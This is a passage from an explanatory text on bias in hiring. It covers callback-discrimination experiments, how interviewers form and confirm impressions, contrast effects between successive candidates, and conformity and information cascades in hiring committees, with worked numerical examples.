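| Older | 34% fewer | 38% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Physical disability | 46% fewer | 33% fewer | 21% fewer |
| Mental disability or disorder | 38% fewer | 19% fewer | 15% fewer |
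| Less physically attractive | 37% fewer | 29% fewer | 18% fewer |
| Gay or lesbian, usually shown by membership of an organisation | 30% fewer | 44% fewer | 22% fewer |
| Female | slightly more | 7% more | 6% more |

In the 2023 analysis, ethnic minorities as a whole received 29% fewer callbacks. On that basis, Lippens, Neyt and Baert concluded in IZA World of Labor that disabled, older and less attractive people face more discrimination than ethnic minorities do. The newer figures make this ranking doubtful. After adjustment, applicants of Middle Eastern or North African origin have the largest penalty in the table, and the penalties for disability are about half those in the 2023 analysis. An average for all ethnic minorities is also a poor guide to any one group. In the 2023 analysis, Northern and Western Europeans applying outside their own group received 19% fewer callbacks, while Hispanic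 applicants, mostly in the United States, received almost as many as the majority.

Results for disability are particularly hard to interpret. Researchers try to choose jobs in which the disability would make no difference, but an advertisement may leave out a duty that the applicant could not perform. Some of the rejections may then be legitimate, and the measured gap may overstate discrimination.

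The age penalty generally grows with the difference in age between applicants. Most experiments compare an applicant of about 50 with one of about 30. When Kline and colleagues gave some applicants graduation dates that implied an age over 40, contacts fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

The figure for gay and lesbian applicants is the least reliable. Researchers usually indicate sexual orientation by mentioning membership of an organisation that supports gay rights, so employers may be reacting to the activism. Lippens collected 13 estimates from experiments that indicated orientation without such an affiliation, and these showed almost no penalty. Kline and colleagues found no significant penalty even for membership of an LGBTQ club.

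### Why the average for gender misleads

On average, an applicant's sex seems to matter little. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 American studies covering 243,202 applications. Women received about 5% more callbacks than men, a difference that could be due to chance. *Gender composition predicts gender bias* (Galos and Coppock, 2023) combined 57 studies from around the world and found that women had an average advantage of 1.2 percentage points.

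Galos and Coppock see little scientific interest in that average, because it depends on which jobs researchers happened to choose. They looked up the share of women in each occupation in the country concerned, and fitted a line to the results:

effect of being a woman, in percentage points = −3.0 + 8.15 × share of women in the occupation

The line predicts a disadvantage for women of 2.2 points in an occupation where 10% of workers are women, and an advantage of 4.3 points where 90% are. A researcher who tested only one of these occupations would report discrimination against women in the first case and against men in the second. A researcher who split the applications evenly between the two would find an advantage for women of about one point, close to the worldwide average, even though employers in both occupations treat the sexes differently.

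Single experiments are usually too small to reveal this pattern. Galos and Coppock could estimate a separate slope for 37 of the studies they analysed, and it was statistically significant in only seven. Kline and colleagues found a similar pattern across companies. The average gender gap was close to zero, but some firms favoured men and others women. The gap's standard deviation between firms was 2.7 percentage points, larger than that of the racial gap.

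Park and Oh confirm that the share of women in an occupation predicts the gender gap in callbacks in the United States, whereas its pay, prestige and skill level do not. Men who applied for nursing jobs received fewer than half as many callbacks as women. Men did better in engineering and law, but the studies included too few applications to rule out chance. In female-dominated occupations, White women had an advantage over White men, but the studies found no comparable advantage for Black women over Black men. The estimates for Black applicants are imprecise, so a smaller advantage may exist.

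Discrimination against men in some jobs does not cancel out discrimination against women in others. Galos and Coppock point out that male-dominated occupations tend to pay better, so employers who favour whichever sex is already in the majority help preserve the earnings gap between men and women.

### Changes over time and in recessions

Discrimination by ethnicity has changed little in recent decades, despite new laws and corporate diversity programmes. IZA World of Labor attributes all of the apparent decline in European experiments between 2005 and 2020 to a change in whom researchers studied, since later experiments included more applicants of European and Turkish origin and fewer of Middle Eastern and North African origin. But discrimination fell in France, where it had been very high, and rose in the Netherlands.

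The evidence on gender is less settled. *On the trajectory of discrimination* reported that bias against women in male-typed jobs had disappeared, which seems to conflict with Galos and Coppock's line. The two findings are compatible if the whole line has moved upwards, so that women lose less in male-dominated jobs than they used to and gain more in female-dominated ones. Park and Oh found no significant trend in the United States, but most of their studies date from after 2010, so there is little earlier evidence for comparison.

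Discrimination may also increase when unemployment is high, as Becker's model of taste-based discrimination predicts. In the model, an employer who dislikes a group loses good workers by turning its members away. With 140 applicants for one vacancy, he can easily find another candidate he likes better, but with six he may have to leave the post empty.

Lippens tested this by matching experiments to the unemployment rate at the time. Across all groups and countries, the link between unemployment and discrimination was weak and could be due to chance. It was much clearer for ethnic minorities in Western Europe, whose callback ratio fell by about 7% for each percentage point that unemployment was above the level that would balance jobseekers and vacancies. He estimates that if the two were in balance, the average ethnic penalty there would shrink from 17% to 2%. He found a similar link for older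 workers but none for ethnic minorities in North America.

A second analysis covered the quarters just after unemployment began to rise. Callback ratios fell by 15–22% in the first quarter but had largely recovered by the second, while unemployment was still rising. Becker's theory does not predict such a quick recovery. Lippens suggests that employers may have been expecting the economy to improve, or that he could not date the experiments precisely enough. The estimate of 2% is best read as a projection from a statistical model, since nobody has observed the balanced labour market it describes.

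### Objections to the method

Critics often object that employers infer social class as well as race from a name such as Lakisha. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between the callbacks a name received and the education of mothers who gave their children that name. They also argued that if employers were worried about class, a good address should have helped Black applicants more than white ones, which it did not. Lippens's data also count against this objection, since applications that directly indicate a low social class get only about 4% fewer callbacks after adjustment. Still, employers may associate all distinctively Black names with poverty, whatever the mothers' education. The experiments measure the effect of having such a name, and Black applicants called Emily or Greg may fare differently.

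The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out a subtler problem, which occurs even when two files are identical. An employer has to guess at what the files leave out, and she may think one group varies more than the other in those respects. Suppose the hospital's recruiter calls the applicants most likely to have an ability above 65. She believes that, among people with the same file, average ability is the same in both groups, but the standard deviation is 10 for northerners and 12 for southerners.

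| Average ability that the file suggests | Northerner's chance of exceeding 65 | Southerner's chance of exceeding 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| 70 | 69% | 66% |

The recruiter prefers the southerner when both have the weaker file and the northerner when both have the stronger one, so which group appears to suffer discrimination depends on the résumé the experimenter chooses. Unequal variation between the groups can also hide a real penalty. If the recruiter disliked southerners and required an ability of 68 from them, a southerner with the weaker file would have a 6.7% chance of meeting her standard, the same as the northerner, and the experiment would show no gap.

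David Neumark, another economist, devised a correction for experiments that include résumés of different quality. The more an employer thinks a group varies in ways she cannot see, the less a credential affects her estimate of whether a member will meet her standard. If she values the credential equally in both groups, a researcher can work out the difference in variation from how much a better résumé raises each group's callback rate, and then remove its effect.

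In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better résumés helped Black applicants less than white applicants. By this reasoning, that would mean employers saw Black applicants as more varied. Because only a small share of applicants got callbacks, greater variation should have worked in Black applicants' favour, as it does for southerners in the first row of the table. The measured gap would then understate how much more employers demanded of Black applicants. But this assumes that employers value credentials equally for both groups. An employer who loses interest on seeing a Black name, and skims the rest, would also respond little to a better résumé.

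The objection concerns how to explain a gap and how far to generalise from it, but it does not excuse a recruiter who treats identical files differently because of where the applicants come from. Kline and colleagues set out to measure such unequal treatment "however motivated", and note that American law prohibits it either way.

Experiments that send only written applications also can't show who would be hired. In older studies, actors attended interviews, and those from minorities were less likely to receive an offer even after a callback. IZA World of Labor reports that ethnic discrimination appears almost to triple by the interview stage, and that discrimination at this stage is only weakly correlated with discrimination at the first reading. A company that sends out callbacks fairly may therefore still hire unfairly. On the other hand, researchers choose which employers receive fictitious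 applications, while real applicants can try to avoid employers with a bad reputation. If discrimination is concentrated in relatively few firms, applicants who know which ones they are could escape part of it.

Publication bias is a more serious problem for the pooled figures. Journals may be more likely to accept an experiment that finds discrimination, and a small experiment has to find a large gap to be statistically significant. In *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026) examined experiments on jobs and rented housing and found that less precise studies reported larger ethnic gaps. They estimated that an experiment with 100 applications per group would typically report a callback ratio about 9% lower than one with 1,000. They found no such pattern for gender. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert had earlier concluded that most of their results held up under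 checks for publication bias, but the adjustments in Lippens's larger dataset cut many gaps by a quarter or more. Substantial penalties remain after these adjustments for most of the ethnic groups and for older applicants.

### What a gap reveals about the employer's reasons

Random assignment shows that the name caused the gap in callbacks, but not why it affected the evaluator's decision. Dislike of the group, a belief about its average productivity, or a changed idea of what the job requires could each produce the same gap. No résumé contains everything that matters to an employer, so employers can still draw inferences from the name even when a résumé gives plenty of information about productivity. Galos and Coppock recall an early hope that such detailed résumés would rule out these inferences and so isolate dislike.

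Varying a second fact can make some explanations less plausible. If employers avoided Black applicants only because they feared a lack of skill, evidence of skill should have narrowed the gap, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found that the gap widened instead. They also found much the same gap in every occupation and industry they tested, and concluded that existing economic models poorly explained their results as a whole. Kline and colleagues found larger gaps in sectors where staff interact with people a lot, which suggests that some employers may be acting on what they think customers want. The smaller gaps at profitable firms fit Becker's theory, though profitable firms may differ from others in many ways.

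Callback gaps may also depend on how a company organises its hiring. Kline and colleagues found much smaller gaps at companies where many callbacks came from the same phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruitment. Managers at those companies may be as prejudiced as managers elsewhere but have less say in who gets a call.

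## How interviews mislead interviewers

An interview could correct some of the errors evaluators make when reading applications. The head of purchasing and the ward manager have 45 minutes with each of the hospital's eight candidates, and they should learn more from a detailed answer about a late delivery than from a name or a job title. But interviewers also react to a candidate's voice, her hobbies and the person they interviewed just before her, and they find it hard to keep these reactions out of their scores.

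### The first few minutes

Interviewers form an impression almost at once, but they usually take longer to decide. In an older review of interview research, Judge, Higgins and Cable wrote that interviewers on average reach a final decision four minutes into a 30-minute interview. Later evidence suggests that they take longer than that. Frieder, Van Iddekinge and Raymark (2015), in *How quickly do interviewers reach decisions?*, asked interviewers after each interview how long they had taken to decide. Government Executive's *Here's How Quickly Interviewers Decide Whether or Not to Hire Someone* (2015) reports that the interviewers made about 30% of their decisions in the first five minutes and 60% in the first 15. These figures are the interviewers' own estimates, and people may not know exactly when they made up their minds.

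Frieder and colleagues found that interviewers took longer to decide on each of the first few applicants, but began to decide faster after about four. If the hospital's interviewers do the same, the last of the eight candidates will have less time to change the interviewers' minds. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Job Interviews, Earlier in the Day May Be Better*, the researchers could not tell whether slower decisions were better.

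*First Impressions at Work* (Yang, Swider and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 204 samples, is the largest study of what goes into a first impression. How a person communicates, including tone of voice, facial expression and gestures, had the strongest and most consistent effect, followed by physical appearance. The content of what people said, or of their résumés, had the weakest effect, though Swider had expected it to have the strongest. He told HRD, in *Your looks matter more than your resume, workplace study finds*, that impressions from the first few minutes correlated at 0.51 with impressions of the same person at least a month later (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). First impressions also predicted outcomes such as hiring and performance ratings, though the correlation fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 over a month.

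A first impression could last because people refuse to revise it or because it was right. Barrick, Swider and Stewart (2010) found some support for the second explanation in *Initial evaluations in the interview*. They studied structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions and is scored on fixed scales. Interviewers rated each candidate after a few minutes of small talk, before the questions began. Candidates who made a better first impression tended to receive higher interview scores (a correlation of 0.42) and more internship offers (0.22).

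The first interviewer's impressions of competence also predicted the scores that other interviewers gave, even when those interviewers had skipped the small talk. These impressions explained 5% of the variation in scores beyond what liking and similarity explained. Liking and similarity had no significant relation to other interviewers' scores. The early impression of competence therefore reflects something about the candidate that other people notice too, while liking seems to depend more on the interviewer.

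Two interviewers can agree and both be wrong, though, because the same confident voice may impress them both. In *Candidate characteristics driving initial impressions during rapport building* (2012), Barrick and colleagues found that more extraverted and verbally skilled candidates made better first impressions in 130 mock interviews. Verbal skill matters less for checking invoices than for arguing with suppliers.

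Swider, Barrick and Harris (2016), in *Initial Impressions*, tried to separate the information in a first impression from the error. Interviewers chatted with 163 accountancy students, noted their impressions, and then asked 12 standard questions. Experts scored the same answers from a video that left out the chat. Fradera (2016) reports in *Psychologists have looked into the importance of the pre-interview chitchat* that students who made a good first impression got higher scores from the interviewers than the experts' scores would predict. If the experts are a fair standard, that difference is error. But the experts also tended to give these students higher scores, so the small talk partly predicted how well they would answer.

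The distortion was greatest in the first few questions and had mostly disappeared by the last. It can still affect the result, because interviewers usually average the scores. If an interviewer adds half a point to the first four of 12 answers, the average rises by a sixth of a point, which is enough to lift a candidate from just below the cut-off to above it.

### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency to let one good trait, or a good overall impression, influence how we judge everything else about a person. An interviewer who finds a candidate charming may also rate her as organised and good with figures, although he has learned nothing about either. Yang and colleagues found that people tend to form one broad judgement of a new acquaintance, so their ratings of traits such as warmth and competence rise and fall together. Some of these judgements may be accurate, since people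 who are good at one thing are often good at others, so a correlation between ratings does not by itself prove a halo effect.

A halo effect makes an interview form look more informative than it is. Suppose the ward manager scores each candidate on four criteria and averages the results, and each score has a typical error of 10 points. If the four errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the average has a typical error of 5. If all four scores come largely from the same overall impression, so that their errors correlate at 0.8, the average has a typical error of 9.2, which is only slightly better than a single score.

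### Preference for similar people

Interviewers often use small talk to find something they have in common with the candidate. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people who hired for elite American law firms, investment banks and consulting firms, and spent nine months observing recruitment at one firm. More than half of them called "fit" their most important criterion at the interview stage, ahead of analytical thinking and communication. By fit they mostly meant similar hobbies, experiences and manner. About four-fifths used some version of an "airplane test". One banker asked himself whether he would want to be stranded with the candidate at Minneapolis airport in a snowstorm.

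Rivera also showed evaluators invented résumés. One belonged to Blake, who had good grades, relevant work experience, and an interest in lacrosse, squash and rowing. A hiring manager at a law firm that saw itself as "scrappy" turned him down because of the sports. A manager at a more patrician investment bank chose him partly because of the lacrosse.

The evaluators did this partly because they worked more than 65 hours a week, often away from home, and wanted colleagues whose company they would enjoy. They also thought most of the technical work could be taught. Their firms lost many recruits within a few years and hoped that people who fitted in would stay longer. Rivera cites research in which employees whose working habits and values matched their employer's were more satisfied, performed better and stayed longer. But her evaluators mostly matched people on what they did outside work,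 and they treated skill with clients as a separate criterion. She recorded what they believed about retention but did not track whether their recruits stayed.

Elite firms probably rely on cultural similarity more than most employers do. Their applicants come from a few prestigious universities and have similar grades, so evaluators look for other differences. The hospital's candidates probably differ more in relevant experience. It is also unclear how far interviewers favour people of their own race or sex. Judge and colleagues reported that interviewers give higher ratings to applicants similar to themselves, but Rivera describes later findings on race and sex as inconsistent, with some studies finding the opposite effect or none.

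If interviewers have varied backgrounds, their preferences for people like themselves add noise to their scores, and averaging the scores removes some of it. If everyone on the panel rowed at university, they all tend to favor rowers. This biases the panel against candidates who could not afford to row or had no interest in it, and adding another rower won't correct the bias.

### Questions that confirm an early view

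An interviewer who already has an opinion of a candidate may conduct the interview in a way that confirms it. Dougherty, Turban and Callender (1994), in *Confirming First Impressions in the Employment Interview*, studied three interviewers at a company. The interviewers formed first impressions from application forms and test scores, then recorded their interviews, and independent coders analysed 79 of the tapes. When the first impression was good, the interviewers were warmer, spent more time promoting the company and describing the job, and gathered less information. The candidates' communication and rapport with the interviewer also differed. A candidate who is received warmly may relax and do better, and the interviewer will then feel that his first impression was right.

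Some of this behaviour is sensible, because an employer has to persuade good candidates to take the job, and test scores are a reasonable basis for deciding whom to persuade. The three interviewers also differed significantly in how much they behaved this way, so the findings may not apply to interviewers in general. Phillips and Dipboye (1989) provide some broader support in *Correlational tests of predictions from a process model of the interview*. They surveyed managers and applicants after 164 interviews, and the results supported a model in which interviewers' prior impressions affect the interview in ways that tend to confirm those impressions. However, Dougherty and colleagues describe earlier results on the subject as mixed.

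A confirming question does harm because the answer reveals so little. Suppose the ward manager thinks a candidate has an even chance of being good at the job. The manager can ask the candidate to describe a supplier she got on well with, or an order that went wrong and what she did about it. The invented figures below illustrate how much a question's value depends on whether weak candidates can answer it too.

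| | Good candidates who answer well | Weak candidates who answer well | Chance she is good, after a good answer | Chance she is good, after a poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier she got on well with | 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| Order that went wrong | 70% | 35% | 67% | 32% |

A good answer to the first question barely changes the odds that a candidate is strong, because nearly everyone can give one. An interviewer who likes the candidate and asks ten questions of this kind will hear ten good answers and grow more sure of her, although most weak candidates would have pleased him nearly as often. The second question is more informative because she might give an answer he doesn't like.

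### The candidate who came before

Interviewers also compare each candidate with the last one, so a candidate looks worse after a strong one and better after a weak one. Psychologists have shown this contrast effect in laboratories since the 1970s. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2025), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, measured it in two real, high-stakes selection processes.

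One set of 29,466 interviews came from the admission process for a prestigious German study grant. Each evaluator held 12 interviews over two days and scored candidates from 1 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a yes vote. The other set, of 8,423 interviews, came from the hiring process of a large consulting company. Evaluators typically saw three candidates a day and used a three-point scale, on which only the top score was a recommendation to hire. Neither process had a quota, so a yes for one candidate did not take a place from another.

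In both organisations, the assignment of candidates to evaluators and time slots was effectively random once Radbruch and Schiprowski accounted for gender and for how each organisation grouped its candidates. Strong candidates were therefore no more likely to follow weak ones than to follow other strong ones. The researchers measured a candidate's quality using the scores of her other two evaluators. Those evaluators had seen different people beforehand, so the same contrast could not have affected their scores.

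A grant candidate who followed someone who got a yes vote was about 6 percentage points less likely to get one herself, compared with an average of 37%, a relative reduction of about 15%. In the consulting company, the drop was about 13 points from an average of 31%, or roughly 40%. The effect weakens as an evaluator sees more people, and the consultants saw only three, which explains much of the difference. Each candidate had two interviews in which someone could have gone before her, and a yes vote for one of those predecessors also reduced her final chance of admission or a job offer by about 20%.

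In the grant interviews, the previous candidate's quality had about three times the influence of the average other candidate's, and the next candidate's did not stand out in this way. The strength of the whole group also affected evaluators' scores, and they might have wanted to spread their yes votes evenly. But that wish alone would not explain the previous candidate's larger influence, because it should make the next candidate matter just as much.

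Radbruch and Schiprowski explain the pattern with a model of memory. An evaluator judges a candidate partly on her own merits and partly against a norm, which is an average of earlier candidates as he remembers them. Simplified, the model is:

score = own quality + s × (own quality − norm)

Here, s measures how much the comparison affects the evaluator. In the full model, s is larger when the difference is more striking, but the example below keeps it at 0.25. The norm gives most weight to the candidates who come to mind most easily, usually the most recent ones and those who most resemble the person being interviewed.

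Suppose a middling candidate with a quality of 60 is interviewed third that day, and the hospital makes offers to anyone who scores at least 60. The ward manager gives the previous candidate a weight of 0.6 and the one before that a weight of 0.4.

| First candidate | Second candidate | Norm | Middling candidate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 72 | 57 |
| 80 | 60 | 68 | 58 |
| 40 | 60 | 52 | 62 |
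| 60 | 40 | 48 | 63 |

The candidate gives the same answers each time, but she gets an offer when she follows a weak competitor and none when she follows a strong one. The first two rows contain the same two competitors, but the strong one hurts her chances more when he is interviewed right before her. Since the order is random, the effect favours no particular group and adds noise to the decisions.

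The model also makes predictions that rival explanations do not. If recent memories crowd out older ones, a candidate interviewed an hour ago should affect the current candidate's assessment more when nobody has been interviewed in between, and the grant data confirm this. The previous candidate also had more influence when she was more similar to the current candidate, in traits such as gender and field of study, than the candidate two interviews back was. In the consulting company, the previous candidate's analytical ability had a larger effect on the current candidate's analytical score than on her score for leadership and teamwork.

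The order in which evaluators saw candidates mattered, and experience and interviewer training made no difference. Both findings count against the explanation that evaluators were simply learning what standard to expect, because they would then have given equal weight to everyone they had seen, and experienced evaluators would have had less to learn. The gambler's fallacy, the belief that a good candidate is less likely to come straight after another good one, could also produce alternating votes, but two yes votes in a row did not have the especially strong effect on the third candidate that it predicts. More elaborate versions of both explanations remain possible, but they fit the data less well.

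The contrast effect was about half as strong when an hour or more separated two interviews, and it almost disappeared when a night separated them. It did not measurably shrink when the grant programme began telling evaluators about it before they started.

### Making sense of random answers

After the interview, the evaluator has to combine what she heard with what was already in the file. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested whether the interview helps her judgment in *Belief in the unstructured interview*. At Carnegie Mellon University, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for a particular term. About a third of them could ask whatever they liked, and the rest could ask only questions with a choice of two answers. All of them knew the student's earlier grades, which the researchers told them were the best single predictor.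 Most of them then predicted the average grade of a second student, whom they had not met.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the actual grade |
|---|---|
| Earlier grades and an interview | 0.31 |
| Earlier grades and background information, no interview | 0.61 |
| Earlier grades alone, used mechanically | 0.65 |

The interview made the predictions worse. Dana and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which people rely less on good evidence when they also have a lot of irrelevant detail. Someone who has spent 20 minutes hearing about a student's study habits and taste in music will find it hard to ignore that and go by a number.

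About half of the students who were limited to closed questions also got many meaningless answers, because halfway through the interview the interviewee secretly began answering by a rule. She said yes if the first letters of the last two words in the question came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. She would answer yes to "Do you study on weekends?" but no to "Do you study at weekends?"

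None of the interviews broke down. The researchers asked interviewers whether the interview had provided valuable information. Those who had received random answers gave an average rating of 3.31 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for those who had received honest answers to the same kind of question. The difference could be due to chance, but the interviewers did not find the random answers less useful. Those who received random answers also made predictions that were no less accurate.

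A second study, in which 64 students watched recorded interviews, did not find the same harm. Predictions correlated with grades at 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without. Earlier grades predicted later ones less well for this group of students, so there was less good evidence to dilute. Of the 32 people who watched a wholly random interview, 19 thought it was genuine, even after learning that half of the interviews were random. In a third study, 57% of 169 students said they would rather have a random interview than none when predicting grades.

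The interviewers in these studies were students predicting grades, and the first study covered only seven terms' grades from five interviewees. Few employers have anything that predicts job performance as well as earlier grades predict later ones. But Dana and colleagues also describe a case with real decisions. In 1979 a change in the law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had initially rejected largely because of interviews. By the end of their training and a year of practice, they had done about as well as the students the school had originally preferred.

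An interviewer makes up a story about a candidate after hearing her answers, so the story is bound to fit them, and that fit makes it feel like evidence. If one answer doesn't fit, he can adjust the story or keep asking until he hears something that does. Dana and colleagues describe a candidate who arrived 25 minutes late for an interview and was so relaxed that the panel admired her composure. She had been given the wrong time and thought she was early. The panel could as easily have decided that she was arrogant, and none of their questions would have revealed the mistake.

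A candidate's manner is evidence of composure only if it is more common among composed people than among others in the same situation. Interviewers rarely consider this, because they never hear the other answers a candidate might have given. Effort can add to their confidence. In *The illusion of validity*, people who worked harder on writing interview questions thought the questions were more valid, although the questions were no better.

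The best argument for unstructured interviews is that they may turn up a rare but decisive fact that nobody thought to ask about. The psychologist Paul Meehl replied that if people were good at spotting such facts, they would predict better than statistical rules, and they generally don't. Dana and colleagues point out that this reply overlooks interviewers who may accept many small errors to avoid one disastrous hire. But those interviewers would still need to tell real warning signs from imagined ones, and people who can make sense of random answers are likely to see warning signs in good candidates.

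## Why evaluators follow other evaluators

The bandwagon effect is the tendency to adopt a judgement because others have already adopted it. If two interviewers at a hospital praise a candidate, a finance director who hasn't met the candidate will probably agree with them, and may be right to. Social psychologists call it normative influence when an evaluator joins a majority because she wants its members to accept her, and informational influence when she joins because she thinks they know something she doesn't. A secret ballot would relieve her of the need to please her colleagues, but if she knew how they had voted, she might still follow them because she trusted their judgement.

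### Agreeing in order to be accepted

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed groups of people a line and asked each member to say aloud which of three other lines had the same length. All but one member of each group were working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Although the right answer was easy to see, the 123 real participants gave a wrong one on 36.8% of those trials.

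In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. Each participant sat in a row with five assistants who posed as participants, and heard four of them answer first. Almost no participant made a mistake on the four trials where the assistants answered correctly. On the other six, where the assistants answered wrongly, participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time. Another group earned one Swiss franc for every correct answer, which lowered the error rate only to 25%.

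The same people then answered five political questions aloud, and the researchers randomly varied the assistants' answers. When the assistants said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the assistants said the opposite. Across the five questions, the gap averaged 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38%, but it isn't comparable with the 33% for lines because it combines the effects of a unanimous yes and a unanimous no, and nobody knows what the participants would have said alone.

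These figures don't measure how often hiring committees go wrong. Asch instructed his assistants to give wrong answers, whereas colleagues who have interviewed a candidate are usually worth listening to. The assistants also agreed with one another, while colleagues often disagree. Most participants in such experiments have been students among strangers. Franzen and Mader leave open whether people who know each other feel more pressure to agree or find it easier to dissent. An evaluator who reports to another member of the committee presumably has more to lose by disagreeing than a student who will never see the others again.

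Conformity should be more likely in hiring than in judging lines, partly because no one can check a candidate's future performance by looking more closely. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) covers 48 articles published since 2004. Individual studies in the review found more conformity when the task was ambiguous, when people answered in public and when the majority belonged to the participant's own group. All three conditions are common when colleagues discuss candidates in a meeting.

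The difficulty of a task may also change how people respond to a reward for being right. In a 1996 experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, 90 people answered eyewitness questions after hearing two assistants give wrong answers, and some participants could win $20 for accuracy. The prospect of money cut the error rate by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased conformity when it was hard. One possible explanation is that people conform to avoid standing out when they can see the answer, but rely on others for information when they can't. The experiment was small, and other studies of payment have had conflicting results. But if the result holds for hiring, telling evaluators that a decision is especially important could make them follow each other more closely.

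People can change their public answer without changing their minds. In one of the studies that Capuano and Chekroun reviewed, 241 students acted as jurors and voted before and after a debate. Their votes changed partly because their ratings of the evidence changed, so some of them seem to have been persuaded, while others may have just gone along with the group.

### Following people who may know more

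In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models in which rational people follow one another into error without any wish to please. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) sets out a simple version that applies readily to hiring.

Suppose evaluators vote in turn on whether a candidate would be good at the job, and before anyone assesses her, the chance that she would be is 50%. Each evaluator has a private impression that is right with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. Each knows the earlier votes but not the impressions behind them. Everyone votes for the verdict that is more likely given what they know, and if both are equally likely, they follow their own impression.

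1. The first evaluator has only her own impression, so she votes accordingly.
2. The second evaluator can tell from her vote what her impression was. If his own is the same, he votes as she did. If it is different, the two cancel out and he goes by his own. Either way, his vote reveals his impression.
3. If the first two evaluators disagreed, their impressions cancel out and the third goes by her own. But if both voted yes and her impression is unfavourable, she has two favourable impressions against one, so she votes yes too.

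After two yes votes, the third evaluator votes yes whatever she thinks of the candidate. This starts an information cascade, a sequence of decisions in which people follow their predecessors and disregard their own evidence. The fourth evaluator learns nothing new from her vote, so he is in the same position she was and also votes yes, as does everyone after him. If the first two votes are no, everyone after them votes no.

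The third evaluator isn't being weak or lazy. One favourable impression makes the odds 7 to 3 that the candidate is good, and an unfavourable one makes them 3 to 7. With two favourable impressions and one unfavourable, the odds are:

(7/3) × (7/3) × (3/7) = 7/3

The candidate therefore has a 70% chance of being good, even though the third evaluator's own impression is unfavourable. If she voted no, she would be wrong 70% of the time.

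With three evaluators, voting in turn does not make the majority decision less accurate. The third evaluator ignores her own impression only when the first two agree, and then her vote cannot change the majority. The first two are both right with probability 0.49. They disagree with probability 0.42, and then the third casts the deciding vote and is right 70% of the time. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.784, the same as when three people vote independently.

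| | Majority is right | Vote is unanimous | Unanimous vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voting independently | 78.4% | 37% | 92.7% |
| Three voting in turn | 78.4% | 58% | 84.5% |
| Seven voting independently | 87.4% | 8% | 99.7% |
| Seven voting in turn | 83.4% | 58% | 84.5% |

Of the seven yes votes in a row, only the first two contain any information, and the chance that the candidate is good is 84.5%. Anyone who mistook the votes for seven separate opinions would be almost certain that the candidate was good.

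With seven evaluators, voting in turn also makes the decision worse. On average, only about 3.3 of the seven vote on their own impression, so the decision loses what the others noticed. Adding evaluators hardly helps. The majority is right at most 84.5% of the time however many people vote in turn, while fifteen people voting independently would be right about 95% of the time.

Each evaluator still does better by paying attention to the earlier votes. The third would be right 70% of the time on her own, and is right 78.4% of the time when she takes account of her predecessors. But this harms the people after her, who could have learned from her impression if her vote had revealed it. Economists call this an externality, a harm that a person imposes on others and has no reason to consider. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if everyone could also see their predecessors'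 impressions. A large enough group would then almost certainly reach the right verdict. Evaluators could in principle tell each other what they noticed, though committee discussion has its own difficulties.

Voting in turn also gives the early voters' biases more weight. Suppose seven evaluators are considering a good candidate from the south. One of them is biased against southerners and has only a 50% chance of forming a favourable impression of her. The others don't know about the bias and treat that evaluator's vote like any other.

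| How the seven vote | Good candidate's chance of a majority | Loss due to the biased evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 83.7% | 3.7 points |
| In turn, biased evaluator first | 76.0% | 7.4 points |
| In turn, biased evaluator last | 81.9% | 1.5 points |

A biased evaluator does about twice as much damage when speaking first as when voting independently, and five times as much as when speaking last. If the most senior person always begins, that person's biases will affect the committee's decisions more than anyone else's.

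A cascade is also easy to overturn. Suppose the committee receives a poor reference after six yes votes, and the reference is about as reliable as one evaluator's impression. The reference cancels out one of the two favourable impressions behind the cascade, so an evaluator with doubts of her own can now reasonably vote no. People who agree in order to fit in would be harder to move, because a poor reference doesn't reduce their wish for acceptance. How a group responds to new evidence may therefore indicate why its members agreed.

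The model leaves out some features of real hiring. A score out of ten reveals more about an evaluator's impression than a yes or no does, so later evaluators would learn more from it. Evaluators who attended the same interview may also make the same mistakes, which would make even independent votes less accurate than in the table.

### When other employers seem to have said no

A recruiter can follow the judgment of evaluators she has never met. If an applicant has been out of work for ten months, she may assume that other employers have turned him down. They may have interviewed him or called his referees, so she could reasonably treat the gap in his résumé as evidence of what they found.

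A gap in employment is weaker evidence about an applicant when few firms are hiring, because long searches are then normal. Suppose half of the people who lose their jobs are strong workers and half are weak. When vacancies are plentiful, a strong worker has a 30% chance of finding a job each month and a weak one 15%. After eight months, only 17% of those still looking are strong. If jobs are scarce and the monthly chances are 10% and 5%, 39% of them are strong.

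*Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed* (Farber, Silverman and von Wachter, 2015) reports that between 2008 and 2014, unemployed Americans had about a 25% chance of finding work in a given month early in their unemployment, but about a 10% chance after a year. This could happen even if employers ignored employment gaps, because people who find jobs quickly may be better qualified or search harder. To isolate the employers' reaction, economists have randomly assigned gaps to fictitious applications.

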